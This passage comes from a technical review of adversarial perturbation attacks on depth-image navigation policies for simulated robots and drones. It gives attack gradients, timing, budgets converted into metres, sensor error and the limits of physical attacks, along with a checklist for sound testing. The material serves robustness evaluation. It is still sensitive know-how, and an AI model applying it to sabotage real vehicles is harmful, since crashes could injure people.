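Hickling and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each attacked input, whereas in *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) looked for one universal perturbation, δ, that would work for whole journeys. They attacked simulated robots in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes, where each robot had up to 500 actions to reach a given point. The robots used policies that Habitat's developers had released after training them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some policies took colour images as input and others took depth images. The policies are stochastic. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the robot draws its next action from those probabilities.

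The simplest way to find δ is to record images from normal runs and search for the pattern that most reduces the probability of the policy's preferred action. But this method treats each image independently, so it ignores that a wrong turn at the only doorway can ruin the run, while one in an open room may delay the robot by only a second. Once the attack begins, the robot also ends up in places that the recorded images don't cover.

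Ying and colleagues dealt with both problems by treating the perturbation as part of the policy. A policy that receives s + δ behaves exactly like a different policy that receives s. The attacker can therefore borrow the mathematics for training a policy, keep the weights fixed, adjust δ instead, and aim for low reward. They call the result the disturbed policy gradient:

∇J(δ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s + δ) ]

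J(δ) is the attacked robot's expected total reward, with each later step's reward discounted by a factor γ. E is an average over the situations s that the robot meets under attack and the actions a it takes in them. The robot takes action a with probability π(a | s + δ), and both gradients are with respect to δ. Q(s, a) is the expected reward from the moment the robot takes action a in situation s, with the attack still running.

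The attacker runs the robot with the current δ and records what it does. For each action, the attacker works out which change to δ would make that action more likely and weights the change by how well the run went afterwards. The attacker then adds up the weighted changes, moves δ in the opposite direction so that actions leading to high reward become less likely, and repeats the process with new runs.

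Ying and colleagues offer two ways to estimate Q. Reward UAP (universal adversarial perturbation) uses the rewards that followed each action, or the victim's own estimate of them. Trajectory UAP uses only the outcome of the run. If the robot arrives at step T, an action at step t gets a value of γ^(T−t), and if it never arrives, all its actions get 0. This suits an attacker who can see whether the robot arrives but can't read its reward. However, failed runs add nothing to the calculation, so the attacker has fewer useful runs as the attack improves. With either method, the attacker needs the policy's weights to compute the gradient.

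The researchers limited the size of the perturbation δ over the whole image. For depth, the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.03, so individual pixels could change by more. The table below gives the share of journeys in which a robot with depth input reached its goal. Each perturbation in the table came from only five recorded runs.

| Test scenes | Journeys | No attack | Images treated separately | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
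|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat-test | 100 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gibson | 994 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Matterport3D | 495 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Accounting for the sequence of events made a very large difference in Gibson, but in Matterport3D the simpler perturbation had already stopped almost every robot. In the Habitat-test scenes, the three methods were equally effective with five recorded runs. With 15 runs, Reward UAP cut the success rate to 0.16, while the rate stayed just below 0.5 under the other two methods.

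The table has no row for random noise of the same size, which is a serious gap for these robots. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for navigation under sensor faults, points out that Habitat renders idealised depth. A policy trained on perfect depth could do badly with any fixed pattern over its images, calculated or not. Calculation does matter in the Gibson results, where perturbations of equal size left success at 0.44 in one case and 0.05 in another, but those results don't show how far an arbitrary pattern would have lowered success from 0.92.

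Failure is also milder in Habitat than in a flight simulator. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), Habitat doesn't simulate the robot's physical dynamics. When a robot steps into a wall, the simulator either slides it along the wall or cancels the step. The attacked robots failed to reach their destinations, but Ying and colleagues did not count how many would have hit something.

They suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could apply a universal perturbation by sticking a patch on the sensor. A patch on a colour camera adds roughly the same pattern to every image. On a stereo depth camera, it would interfere with the matching between the two images, and the attacker would have little control over the resulting distances.

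### Computing an attack before the next frame

A simulator, unlike a moving vehicle, can pause while the attacker computes a perturbation. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and colleagues (2021) timed several attacks on policies playing Atari games at 60 frames per second. At that rate each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, which leaves the attacker about 16 milliseconds after subtracting the policy's own response time.

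On a workstation, FGSM needed 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds for Pong, well within the limit. The paper's universal perturbations took between about 5 seconds and more than two minutes to prepare beforehand, but adding one to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. An older method, which computes a new perturbation from the opening of each game, needed 5 to 7 seconds during play, so the attacker would have had to stop the game to use it.

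Besides its speed, another problem with FGSM is that the attacker has to rewrite frames already stored in memory. Each input to these policies contained four frames, most of them stored before the newest arrived, and FGSM calculates a change to the whole input. Tekgul and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since an attacker who can rewrite the policy's memory could wreck its performance without calculating anything.

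The same problem affects the drone study by Hickling and colleagues. Its policy takes five frames as input, and the attack appears to change all five at every attacked step. An attacker who could only alter frames as they arrived would need five steps to perturb the whole input, which is as long as the study's attack lasted. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker adds it to each new frame, and the altered frames then fill the policy's memory.

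Iterated attacks take longer. On Tekgul and colleagues' workstation, 20 gradient steps would take roughly 26 to 42 milliseconds, which is too long for Atari but short enough for a vehicle that receives ten commands a second. The drone's network was slower, taking about 0.05 seconds to compute one command, as Hickling and colleagues report. Each BIM iteration requires that computation plus the gradient, so 20 iterations would take more than a second if none of the 0.05 seconds is fixed overhead. By then a real drone would have flown 1.5 m and passed the whole stretch where the attack had its largest effect.

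Better hardware and code can greatly reduce the time needed to compute an attack. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes attacks that took only milliseconds per observation, against surgical robots with ordinary cameras. An attacker limited to spare capacity on a drone's own computer would probably be slower, and so has more reason to prepare a universal perturbation in advance.

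Tekgul and colleagues also compared their attacks with random noise, which neither depth study did. With a budget of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1, every attack reduced the score to its minimum in almost every combination of game and training algorithm. Random noise within the same budget had no significant effect. This makes it more likely that the damage to the depth policies also came mostly from the calculated pattern of the perturbations rather than from disturbance alone. However, Atari screens and depth images are very different, and so are the budgets.

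Tekgul and colleagues' attacks were less efficient on two simulated walking robots, whose policies read numbers describing the body instead of images and return continuous commands. The attacks lowered the critic's estimate of future reward and needed a budget of 0.2 to be effective. Lowering that estimate doesn't necessarily change the actor's command, so the researchers suggest that attackers should target the policy's output directly.

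### Newer attacks and newer policies

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, do target the output, and they target all of it. A stochastic policy for continuous commands returns a probability distribution, for example a bell curve over steering angles. Many attacks draw one command from the curve and push the policy away from it. That may achieve little, because a neighbouring command is often nearly as good. Their method, DAPGD, measures how far the entire distribution has moved:

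D = −ln ∫ √( π(a | s*) · π(a | s) ) da

Here s is the clean observation, s* is the perturbed one, and a is a possible command. D, the Bhattacharyya distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. DAPGD increases D in small signed steps within a fixed budget, much as BIM increases the loss. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the observation because D is at its minimum for the clean one, where the gradient is zero and DAPGD couldn't take a first step.

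DAPGD reduced the average reward of a simulated car by 23%, 21% and 41% in three navigation tasks. The best of the seven older attacks reduced it almost as much in two of them. When the car had to drive to a goal, for example, the average reward was 26.0 without an attack, 20.3 under that older attack and 20.0 under DAPGD.

The policies in this newer result take a list of readings from the car's lidar, accelerometer, speedometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, and process it with two layers of 64 nodes. They receive no images, so this is not a result on depth images, even though the car has a lidar and has to avoid hazards. DAPGD needs a policy that returns a distribution over actions, so it would suit the PPO policies in Habitat but not a DDPG drone, whose policy returns a single command.

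Other recent attacks target systems even less like depth-image policies. *AdvNav* (2026) is a black-box attack on robots that follow written instructions. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that use a learned model to predict what will happen next, and uses a universal perturbation as one of its baselines. *Keep on Going* (2025) perturbs the body readings and motor commands of humanoid robots. It trains an attacker to pick the few steps at which a perturbation does the most harm, which is a tougher test than perturbing random steps. The attacks on robot control listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) include many on policies that take lists of numbers as input and several on models that combine vision with language.

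*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), another survey, calls research on attacks against navigation agents relatively limited and includes Ying and colleagues' universal perturbation among its examples. In 2025, Jung and colleagues still cited the AirSim drone study as the existing work on depth images. Nobody appears to have published a stronger or better-controlled pixel attack on a depth-image policy since the two older studies, so they remain the best evidence available.

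However, Sawant and colleagues trained their 2026 drone policy in some environments where false patches covered half of the depth image. A policy that can fly with that much of the image wrong may well be harder to mislead than the two older policies that were attacked, neither of which is known to have had similar training.

The newer drone may also be no harder to fool, because it was trained with random patches rather than adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits on images with random noise, and FGSM still fooled them 86% and 90% of the time, compared with 89% for a similar classifier trained without noise. Those networks were small and only classified digits, so only a test of the drone's own policy can show whether the older success rates still apply or whether noisy training protects it.

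### A checklist for a sound test

1. Match the baseline. Run the same policy with the same safety layers on the same course, and change nothing except the attack. In the AirSim study, this correction alone reduces the damage from 62 points to 45.

2. Add random noise of equal size. One way is to take the calculated perturbation and flip the sign of each pixel's change at random, which keeps the size of every change and destroys the pattern. For a universal perturbation, keep the random pattern fixed from frame to frame as well. If success is 80% without an attack, 70% with noise and 35% with the attack, then 10 of the 45 points lost would have gone with any disturbance of that size.

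3. Add ordinary sensor faults. *NavTrust* includes depth errors modelled on real ones, such as missing readings from shiny surfaces. *AdvNav* compares its attack with simpler changes to the image, and a carefully tuned brightness shift succeeded in only 7.7% of runs on average.

4. Run the closed loop to the end of the episode. Count crashes and timeouts separately, and record the closest approach to an obstacle. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) warns that mission success alone is not enough, since an attack can make a drone pass dangerously close to an obstacle without stopping it from reaching its goal.

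5. State the whole budget. Give the unit, the step size, the number of steps and the largest total change to any pixel, and say whether the attack clips pixels to the valid range.

6. Process the images as the vehicle does. The policy should receive perturbed frames only after the usual cut-off, rescaling and filtering. These steps can change the result: in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026), a filter that replaces each depth pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood was enough to undo the effect of simulated sensor noise on a navigation system. That noise was not adversarial, and an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the calculation.

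7. Keep to the attacker's limits. Measure how long each perturbation takes to compute, apply it that much later, and leave stored frames alone unless the attacker could really reach them. Try the worst moments as well as random ones, particularly the last few metres before an obstacle.

8. Use several seeds and enough runs. A seed sets the random choices in training, and two policies trained from different seeds can differ in their weaknesses, so attack at least a few. Then check the margin of error. With 100 flights, a completion rate of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to confirm a fall to 35%, but 100 flights per condition can't reliably separate 80% from 70%, which is the sort of gap that a noise control may produce.

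## Converting a pixel budget into metres and sensor error

Budgets of 1/255 and 0.03 look tiny on paper. In a depth image they have no physical size until someone says what distance a pixel value of 1 stands for. If the vehicle's software maps distances from 0 to R metres onto pixel values from 0 to 1, then:

change in metres = change in pixel value × R

R is a software setting and may have little to do with the sensor.

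### The drone and Habitat budgets in metres

Hickling and colleagues set R to 100 m because nothing in their simulation could be farther away. If their ε counts 8-bit steps, as seems likely, an ε of 1 is 100/255 = 0.39 m, and a single FGSM step with an ε of 5 moves every pixel by almost 2 m. Over the 20 unclipped steps of the attack they settled on, a pixel could move this far from its true distance:

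20 × 100 m / 255 ≈ 7.8 m

That figure is calculated from the published settings, not measured. Many pixels' depth values would have changed less, and the code may have clipped the result even though the printed equation doesn't. A pixel whose depth changed by a quarter as much would still be wrong by about 2 m on a 20 m course.

The attack changed the turn command most when a pillar was 1.5 m away. A shift of 20 steps would change the pillar's depth reading to 9.3 m if upward or −6.3 m if downward, and no sensor can output a negative distance.

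A smaller R would have made the same budget much smaller in metres. Real depth cameras don't need a 100 m scale. The ZED 2 covers 0.4 to 20 m by default and 40 m at most, according to Stereolabs' *Depth Settings*. *8 sensors and rendering*, a guide to a drone simulator, shows a sensor that rescales distances between 0.2 and 10 m. *GG-Nav* (2026), which studies robot navigation in Habitat, also uses a 10 m limit.

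| R | Example | One 8-bit step | 20 steps in one direction | A change of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Hickling and colleagues | 0.39 m | 7.8 m | 3 m |
| 20 m | ZED 2, default limit | 0.08 m | 1.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 m | *GG-Nav* | 0.04 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| 5 m | Jin and Shimada | 0.02 m | 0.4 m | 0.15 m |

The large R may even have helped the attack. All the distances that mattered on the drone's course fell in the bottom fifth of the scale, so the policy had to learn to react to small differences in pixel value.

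The Habitat attack by Ying and colleagues had a root-mean-square budget of 0.03. Habitat's depth values appear to run from 0 to 1, since AI Habitat's *Habitat API Demo* multiplies them by 255 to display them. Ying and colleagues don't give the range in metres. If their robots had the same 10 m depth limit as the robot in *GG-Nav*, the budget was 0.3 m, which is more than the *GG-Nav* robot's radius (0.18 m) or forward step (0.25 m).

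A root-mean-square budget also allows much larger changes in part of the image. If the perturbation is confined to a fraction p of the pixels, each can change by 0.03/√p. For 1% of the pixels, that is 0.3 of the range, or 3 m on a 10 m scale. The paper doesn't give the largest change to any pixel.

The depth budget was also large compared with the paper's budget for attacks on colour images, which was 0.5. AI Habitat's demo draws colour values without rescaling them, which suggests that they run from 0 to 255. On that scale, 0.5 is 0.2% of the range, so the depth budget of 3% is fifteen times as large.

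### Stereo error grows with the square of distance

Whether 0.3 m is a lot depends on how wrong the sensor already is. For a stereo camera, the error follows from the relation between depth and disparity, z = f · b / disparity. Differentiating gives the change in depth per pixel of disparity:

dz / d(disparity) = −f · b / disparity²

Replacing the disparity with f · b / z and dropping the sign gives:

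δz ≈ z² · δdisparity / (f · b)

For the RealSense D435, f · b is roughly 650 × 0.05 = 32.5. The table uses an illustrative error of a tenth of a pixel in how the camera matches patches, since the real error depends on texture and light. Doubling this matching error doubles the depth error. The last two columns use the exact relation because the approximation holds only for small errors.

| True distance | Error from a 0.1-pixel mismatch | Mismatch that adds 0.3 m | Mismatch that adds 7.8 m |
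|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.3 cm | 7.5 pixels | 28.8 pixels |
| 3 m | 2.8 cm | 1.0 pixel | 7.8 pixels |
| 10 m | 31 cm | 0.09 pixels | 1.4 pixels |

At 10 m, far outside the D435's ideal range, which ends at 3 m, a 0.3 m perturbation is about the size of the camera's own error. At 1 m, it is about a hundred times the camera's error at that distance. A budget that allows every pixel the same change in metres is therefore a poor model of stereo camera error. An attacker who wanted to hide in stereo noise would keep the budget constant in disparity instead. With a budget of 0.3 pixels, they could move a surface by about 1 cm at 1 m, 8 cm at 3 m and 92 cm at 10 m.

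This works against the attacker, because near obstacles matter most. Hickling and colleagues' attack had its strongest effects when an obstacle was 1.5 to 2 m away, a distance at which a stereo camera's error should be around a centimetre.

*Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, tested a depth policy by adding random noise to the inverse depth (1/z) of every pixel, without retraining the policy. Inverse depth is proportional to disparity, so the resulting error in metres also grows with z². The paper measured performance by SPL, a success rate that gives less credit to runs with detours. In Gibson scenes, the noise lowered the depth policy's SPL by 0.13, while a conventional system that builds a map and plans a path lost 0.02. With more noise, the policy's SPL fell to 0.12 and the conventional system failed catastrophically.

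This is close to the noise comparison that the Habitat attack lacked, but the printed noise levels can't both be right. The standard deviation is 0.4 in the first test and then "increases" to 0.1. If the 0.4 is a slip for 0.04 and the unit is per metre, the error at 3 m was:

3² × 0.04 = 0.36 m

That is about the size of Ying and colleagues' budget on a 10 m scale, and their perturbations lowered SPL in Gibson from 0.84 to between 0.02 and 0.30, a drop of at least 0.54. If 0.4 is correct, the random errors were ten times larger and still lowered SPL by only 0.13. Either way, the calculated pattern did much more harm than random noise. The comparison is shaky, though, because the paper doesn't give the unit, and noise added to depth already rescaled from 10 m to 1 would have been ten times smaller in metres. The random noise also differed from pixel to pixel and, presumably, from frame to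 frame, whereas the universal perturbation stayed fixed.

### Timing error in lidars and time-of-flight cameras

A sensor that times light has an error of:

δz = c · δt / 2

Here c is the speed of light and δt the timing error. A timing error of 67 picoseconds produces a depth error of 1 cm, 2.6 nanoseconds produces 0.39 m, and 52 nanoseconds produces 7.8 m. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so the error doesn't grow with z² as it does in stereo, although faint returns from dark or distant surfaces are harder to time. If a lidar's data sheet gives an error of 3 cm, for example, one 8-bit step on the drone's 100 m scale (0.39 m) is 13 times that error at any distance where the data sheet's figure holds.

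Continuous-wave cameras measure phase, which repeats every 7.5 m when the light is modulated at 20 MHz. A 0.3 m error is then a phase error of 14 degrees, and a camera using only that frequency couldn't tell it from a 7.8 m error.

Data-sheet figures usually describe good conditions, so it's better to measure the sensor on the vehicle. A simple test is to record a hundred or so images of a flat wall at each of several distances that matter to the vehicle, checking each distance with a tape measure. The difference between the average reading and the tape measurement is the constant error, and the spread between images is the noise. It's best to then repeat the test with something dark and something shiny.

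When a network estimates depth from a single colour image, neither the stereo formula nor the timing formula applies, so the error has to be measured. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tests a robot that predicts depth this way, citing the noise and limited range of real depth sensors.

### Missing pixels and range limits

Real sensors also leave gaps, and these can be much larger than any error in the table. Sawant and colleagues flew a quadrotor with a RealSense D455 down a corridor, with the camera's infrared projector switched off to degrade its depth images. Over seven flights, an average of 25–30% of the depth pixels were degraded, and in the worst image 61% were. Small dropouts look like speckle, while reflective or textureless surfaces leave large connected holes.

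Holes in the depth image can disable a policy even when they are placed at random. Sawant and colleagues tested an older depth-only policy, trained only on clean images, in a simulated room with no obstacles. It reached its goal in 99.95% of episodes without holes, but in only 0.28% when random square patches of invalid depth covered half of the image. Most of the failures were timeouts, but 27% of all episodes with the patches ended in a crash, presumably into the walls or floor.

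The effect of a hole depends on the value the software writes into it. The robot simulator Isaac Lab can set depths beyond the maximum range to that maximum, set them to zero, or leave them as infinity (*Source code for isaaclab.sensors.camera.camera_cfg*). *PathLift* (2026) marks them as "not a number" to imitate a real camera.

The way the software handles out-of-range pixels can turn a small perturbation into a very large one. Suppose the limit is 10 m, a wall is 9.9 m away, and an attacker adds 0.2 m to the wall's depth before the image is clipped. If the software sets out-of-range pixels to the maximum, the policy receives 10 m, an error of only 0.1 m. But if it sets them to zero, the policy receives 0 m, an error of 9.9 m.

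### Which perturbations survive processing

Policies trained in simulation are often adapted before they run on a real robot. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes moving a Habitat-trained policy to a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The team matched the depth range and field of view to the real camera, trained the policy with noise fitted to that camera, and ran the real depth images through a correction step. An attack calculated on clean Habitat images would have to remain effective despite all these changes.

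The table below compares two perturbations of a flat wall. In the fine pattern, every pixel moves 0.39 m nearer or farther at random. In the coarse pattern, a patch much larger than the filter moves 0.39 m as a block.

| Processing step | Fine pattern | Coarse patch |
|---|---|---|
| Down-sample from 640 × 480 to 80 × 60 by averaging | About 0.05 m remains | Survives |
| Down-sample by keeping one pixel in 64 | 0.39 m remains | Survives |
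| Smooth with a 3 × 3 average | About 0.13 m remains | Survives, with softer edges |
| Smooth with a 3 × 3 median | 0.39 m remains, in larger blotches | Survives |
| Clip at 5 m | Vanishes where the true and false distances both exceed 5 m | Same |
| Fill holes from neighbouring pixels | Can spread into the holes | Can spread into the holes |

Down-sampling by averaging 64 pixels into one reduces random error by a factor of eight, the square root of 64. Keeping one pixel in 64 does not reduce the error, and the attacker only has to alter that one pixel.

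The median filter removes isolated bad pixels and reduces ordinary noise, in which most errors are small, but it is less useful against FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full budget. The median of nine values that are each 0.39 m too high or too low is also 0.39 m too high or too low. The filter does rearrange the pattern, which may be enough to spoil an attack that depends on exact pixels. Averaging could reduce a calculated pattern by less than the table suggests if neighbouring pixels tend to move in the same direction.

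Hole filling can also introduce errors. If a thin pole falls inside a hole and the software fills the hole with depths from the wall behind it, the pole disappears. In an interpolated lidar image like Hickling and colleagues', one false return can change all the pixels filled in around it.

Stereo matching also has a smoothing effect. The software package real_robot, which simulates a stereo depth camera, compares blocks of 7 × 7 pixels by default. The blocks for two neighbouring pixels share 42 of their 49 pixels, so a change in the scene will rarely give neighbouring pixels unrelated errors. An attacker who alters the finished depth image bypasses the matching, and one who alters it just before it enters the network bypasses every step in the table.

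### Physical tests instead of invisibility

Whether a person can see the change is a poor test of an attack on depth images. Studies of adversarial photographs often require that the change be invisible, which makes some sense because people look at photographs. On the drone's 100 m scale, a pillar at 1.5 m has a grey level of about 4 out of 255, and one at 3 m has a level of about 8. Both look black to a person, but a drone that mistakes the first for the second has half as much room to turn as it appears to have.

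The test also fails in the other direction. Sawant and colleagues trained their policy to cope with gaps, and it reached the goal in all seven flights with 61% of its depth pixels degraded, even though such an image would look ruined to a person.

Distance error is a better measure. Each pixel's change can be divided by the sensor's error at that distance. For the D435 at 3 m, a change of 0.39 m is 14 times the error from a 0.1-pixel mismatch, so it would be hard to pass off as noise. The change also needs comparing with the vehicle's clearance and speed. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle flies 0.39 m in about a quarter of a second. Averaging over whole surfaces can reveal shifts that single-pixel checks miss. Random noise largely cancels over the thousand pixels of a pillar, but a shift of the whole pillar doesn't, even if it is small enough to pass as noise in any one pixel.

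If another sensor covers the same view, the disagreement between the two indicates the size of the perturbation. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a stereo camera with an error of 2.8 cm and a lidar with an error of 3 cm should typically differ by about 4 cm. A disagreement of 0.39 m is nearly ten times that. The comparison requires properly aligned sensors, particularly at the edges of objects, where a slight misalignment can mean comparing a pillar with the wall behind it.

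Successive images should also agree with the vehicle's motion. A drone that flies straight at a wall at 1.5 m/s and takes ten images a second should measure the wall as 0.15 m closer in each new image. An attack recalculated for every image might move a pixel 0.39 m too far in one and 0.39 m too near in the next, a jump of 0.78 m. A universal perturbation is the same in every image, so on a straight approach the wall still comes closer at the right rate. The perturbation becomes noticeable when the drone turns, because the false bumps keep their place in the image while the wall moves across it.

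## Why many pixels help a digital attack and hinder a physical one

Having more pixels helps an attacker who can write to the image in software and knows the policy's weights, because each pixel then has to change less. Jung and colleagues object that depth images have too many pixels for precise changes to be practical, but that objection does not apply to this attacker.

### How tiny changes add up

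Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … On a drone, the output could be the yaw rate. To increase the output, FGSM raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so the total shift is:

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε · ‖w‖₁

‖w‖₁ has one term for each pixel, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. Each frame from Hickling and colleagues' drone has 32,768 pixels, so if every weight has the same size, w, an attacker who controls every pixel can shift the output by 32,768εw.

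*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of pixels, correcting Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that it grows in direct proportion. Developers give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. With d pixels, a typical weight is proportional to 1/√d, so the shift in the output is proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds before training for a wide class of networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers connect.

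Jin and Shimada's quadrotor uses 4,800-pixel images, and a frame from Hickling and colleagues' drone has 6.8 times as many pixels. Under the √d rule, a network with the larger input would be about 2.6 times as sensitive to the same change per pixel, all else being equal.

The proof covers only changes small enough for the network to behave almost linearly, and it assumes random, independent weights. It doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, weakens the effect.

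Since training changes the weights, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained classifiers. They enlarged 32 × 32 pixel photographs to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and vulnerability still grew with √d. Training on adversarial examples slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Enlarging a photograph adds no detail, but vulnerability grew with image size in much the same way when the team shrank high-resolution photographs instead. None of these networks was a policy or used depth images.

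### The same attack with 32 controls

A physical attacker can't set pixels one at a time. Suppose they can move the same 32,768 pixels only in blocks of 32 × 32, which gives them 32 controls. Suppose also that the weights all have size w but random signs. Most of the positive and negative weights within a block then cancel. The sum of 1,024 random signs is typically about 25.5 in one direction or the other (√(2/π) × √1,024), so the best the attacker can do is:

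32 × 25.5 × εw ≈ 817εw

Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε is even less effective, typically producing a shift of √32,768 × εw, or about 181εw.

| Control over the image | Typical shift in the output | Amplitude needed to match full control | Equivalent of a 0.39 m change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 32,768εw | 1× | 0.39 m |
| 32 blocks | 817εw | 40× | 16 m |
| None (random noise) | 181εw | 181× | 71 m |

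The 0.39 m perturbation is one 8-bit step on the drone's 100 m scale. With block control it grows to about 16 m, which is no longer subtle on a course where the goal was 20 m ahead. A wall 18 m away would appear 2 m away, creating a false obstacle, or a pillar at 1.5 m would appear more than 17 m away, leaving no obstacle at its true position.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives a similar rule. An attacker who can change a d-pixel image only in m randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as large as one who can change it in any direction. For 32 controls and 32,768 pixels, the factor is 32. This is lower than 40 because the paper limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, so the attacker can put more into the blocks that matter most. On four image classifiers, the formula was accurate to within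 10% on average, with as few as one control per 100 pixels, compared with one per 1,024 in the block example.

More pixels don't make the block attack weaker, though, because the physical attacker is limited by having few controls. With weights of size 1/√d, the shifts in the table become 181ε for full control, 4.5ε for blocks and ε for noise. If the image has four times as many pixels and the attacker still has 32 blocks, the shift under full control doubles and the other two stay the same.

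### Neighbouring pixels tend to act together

The random signs in this example make block control look weaker than it probably is. If a real pillar covered 4,000 pixels, most of their effects would cancel, and the command would shift only as much as if about 63 pixels (√4,000) all acted in the same direction. A policy with such weights would therefore barely react to the pillar. Drones trained on depth images do turn to avoid pillars, so many neighbouring pixels must shift the command in the same direction.

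Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found this kind of agreement in a photograph classifier. They replaced the gradient in each square tile of the image with its average, then compared the result with the original gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity stayed relatively high even with large tiles, whereas in the random-sign example it would be only 1/32.

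*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) compares two searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph. The first search could change every pixel independently, and the second could use only low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the image. The amplitudes below are calculated from the paper's mean squared errors, and the last column applies Fawzi and colleagues' rule.

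| Controls, as a share of all pixel values | Photographs misclassified | Amplitude compared with full control | Amplitude if the directions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 1/64 | 100% | 1.6× | 8× |
| 1/256 | 95.5% | 2.4× | 16× |
| 1/1,024 | 56% | 2.4× | 32× |

The last row has the same ratio of controls to pixels as the block example. The attacker needed only 2.4 times the amplitude on average, but the attack failed on 44% of the photographs. If the average leaves out those failures, it understates the difficulty.

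The drone's 0.39 m step becomes 0.9 m at 2.4 times the amplitude, compared with 16 m at about 41 times. On a vehicle whose depth scale ends at 5 m, one 8-bit step is 2 cm, and the same two multipliers give about 5 cm and 0.8 m. These ranges are wide, and the true multiplier for a depth policy is unknown because Guo and colleagues tested a classifier of colour photographs.

Anyone who has the policy can estimate it. For a recorded depth image, compute the gradient gᵢ of the turn command with respect to each pixel, then divide the sum of the absolute values by the same sum taken over blocks:

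penalty = Σ |gᵢ| / Σ over blocks | Σ gᵢ within the block |

The penalty is 1 if all the pixels in each block push the same way, and about 40 in the random-sign example. It's best to use images recorded close to obstacles, where a wrong turn does the most damage, and blocks about as large as the smallest thing an attacker could place. The formula is valid only for small changes, so the full-size shift still has to be tested in the simulator.

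*GSBA$^K$* (2025), a black-box attack on image classifiers, still relies on coarse patterns, drawing its trial noise from the lowest 6.25% of frequency components. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) finds that such patterns also transfer better to networks the attacker doesn't have, and that leading defences for large photographs did little to stop them. The best defence for 32 × 32 photographs held up better, which the paper attributes to images too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. A 60 × 80 depth image is closer to that size than to the 224 × 224 photographs in Guo and colleagues' test, so the low multipliers from that test may be optimistic for an attacker facing a small depth policy.

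### Motion, missing weights and the sensor itself

A physical attacker also has to keep the pattern in the right place. Suppose the image is 256 columns wide and covers 87 degrees. A drone turning at 45 degrees per second shifts the middle of the view by about 11 columns in a tenth of a second. If the signs of a fine pattern vary randomly from pixel to pixel, a shift of even one column makes it no more effective than noise. A block 32 columns wide would still cover two-thirds of its intended area after the 11-column shift. Flying forward also changes the scale, and an obstacle appears 2.5 times as wide in the image from 1 m away as from 2.5 m.

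Adjusting the pattern for every frame would help only if the attacker were fast enough. In the same turn, a delay of 50 milliseconds leaves the pattern 5 columns behind. Nobody can rearrange solid objects that fast, so an attacker who uses objects must choose one arrangement beforehand.

A large number of pixels is an obstacle if the attacker doesn't know the network's weights. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the output changes, but this takes one trial per pixel and one more for the original image. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a photograph classifier would need 268,204 trials. One frame from Hickling and colleagues' drone would need 32,769. At ten frames a second, that would take about 55 minutes, and the drone and everything around it would have to stay still throughout.

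Using 32 blocks would reduce the work to 33 trials, or about 3 seconds. Ilyas and colleagues combined tiles with information from earlier steps of the attack. They averaged 1,117 trials per successful attack and failed on 4.6% of photographs. Their attacker could submit any image and read the classifier's loss, but someone watching a drone from the ground can do neither and would need a copy of the policy or a similar drone to experiment on.

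Even if an attacker knows exactly which depth image they want, there may be no scene that produces it. FGSM can move one pixel 0.39 m nearer and its neighbour 0.39 m farther away. In this example, each pixel covers about 1.5 cm of a wall 2 m from the camera, so the attacker would have to build spikes 1.5 cm wide and 0.78 m long. A stereo camera matches whole patches of the image, so it would probably blur the spikes together or leave holes in the depth image.

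A digital attacker writes the distances into the depth image directly. A physical attacker has to choose a shape or a pattern of light, simulate how the sensor would measure it, and adjust the design. Any error in the simulated sensor becomes an error in the attack.

### One design for many viewpoints

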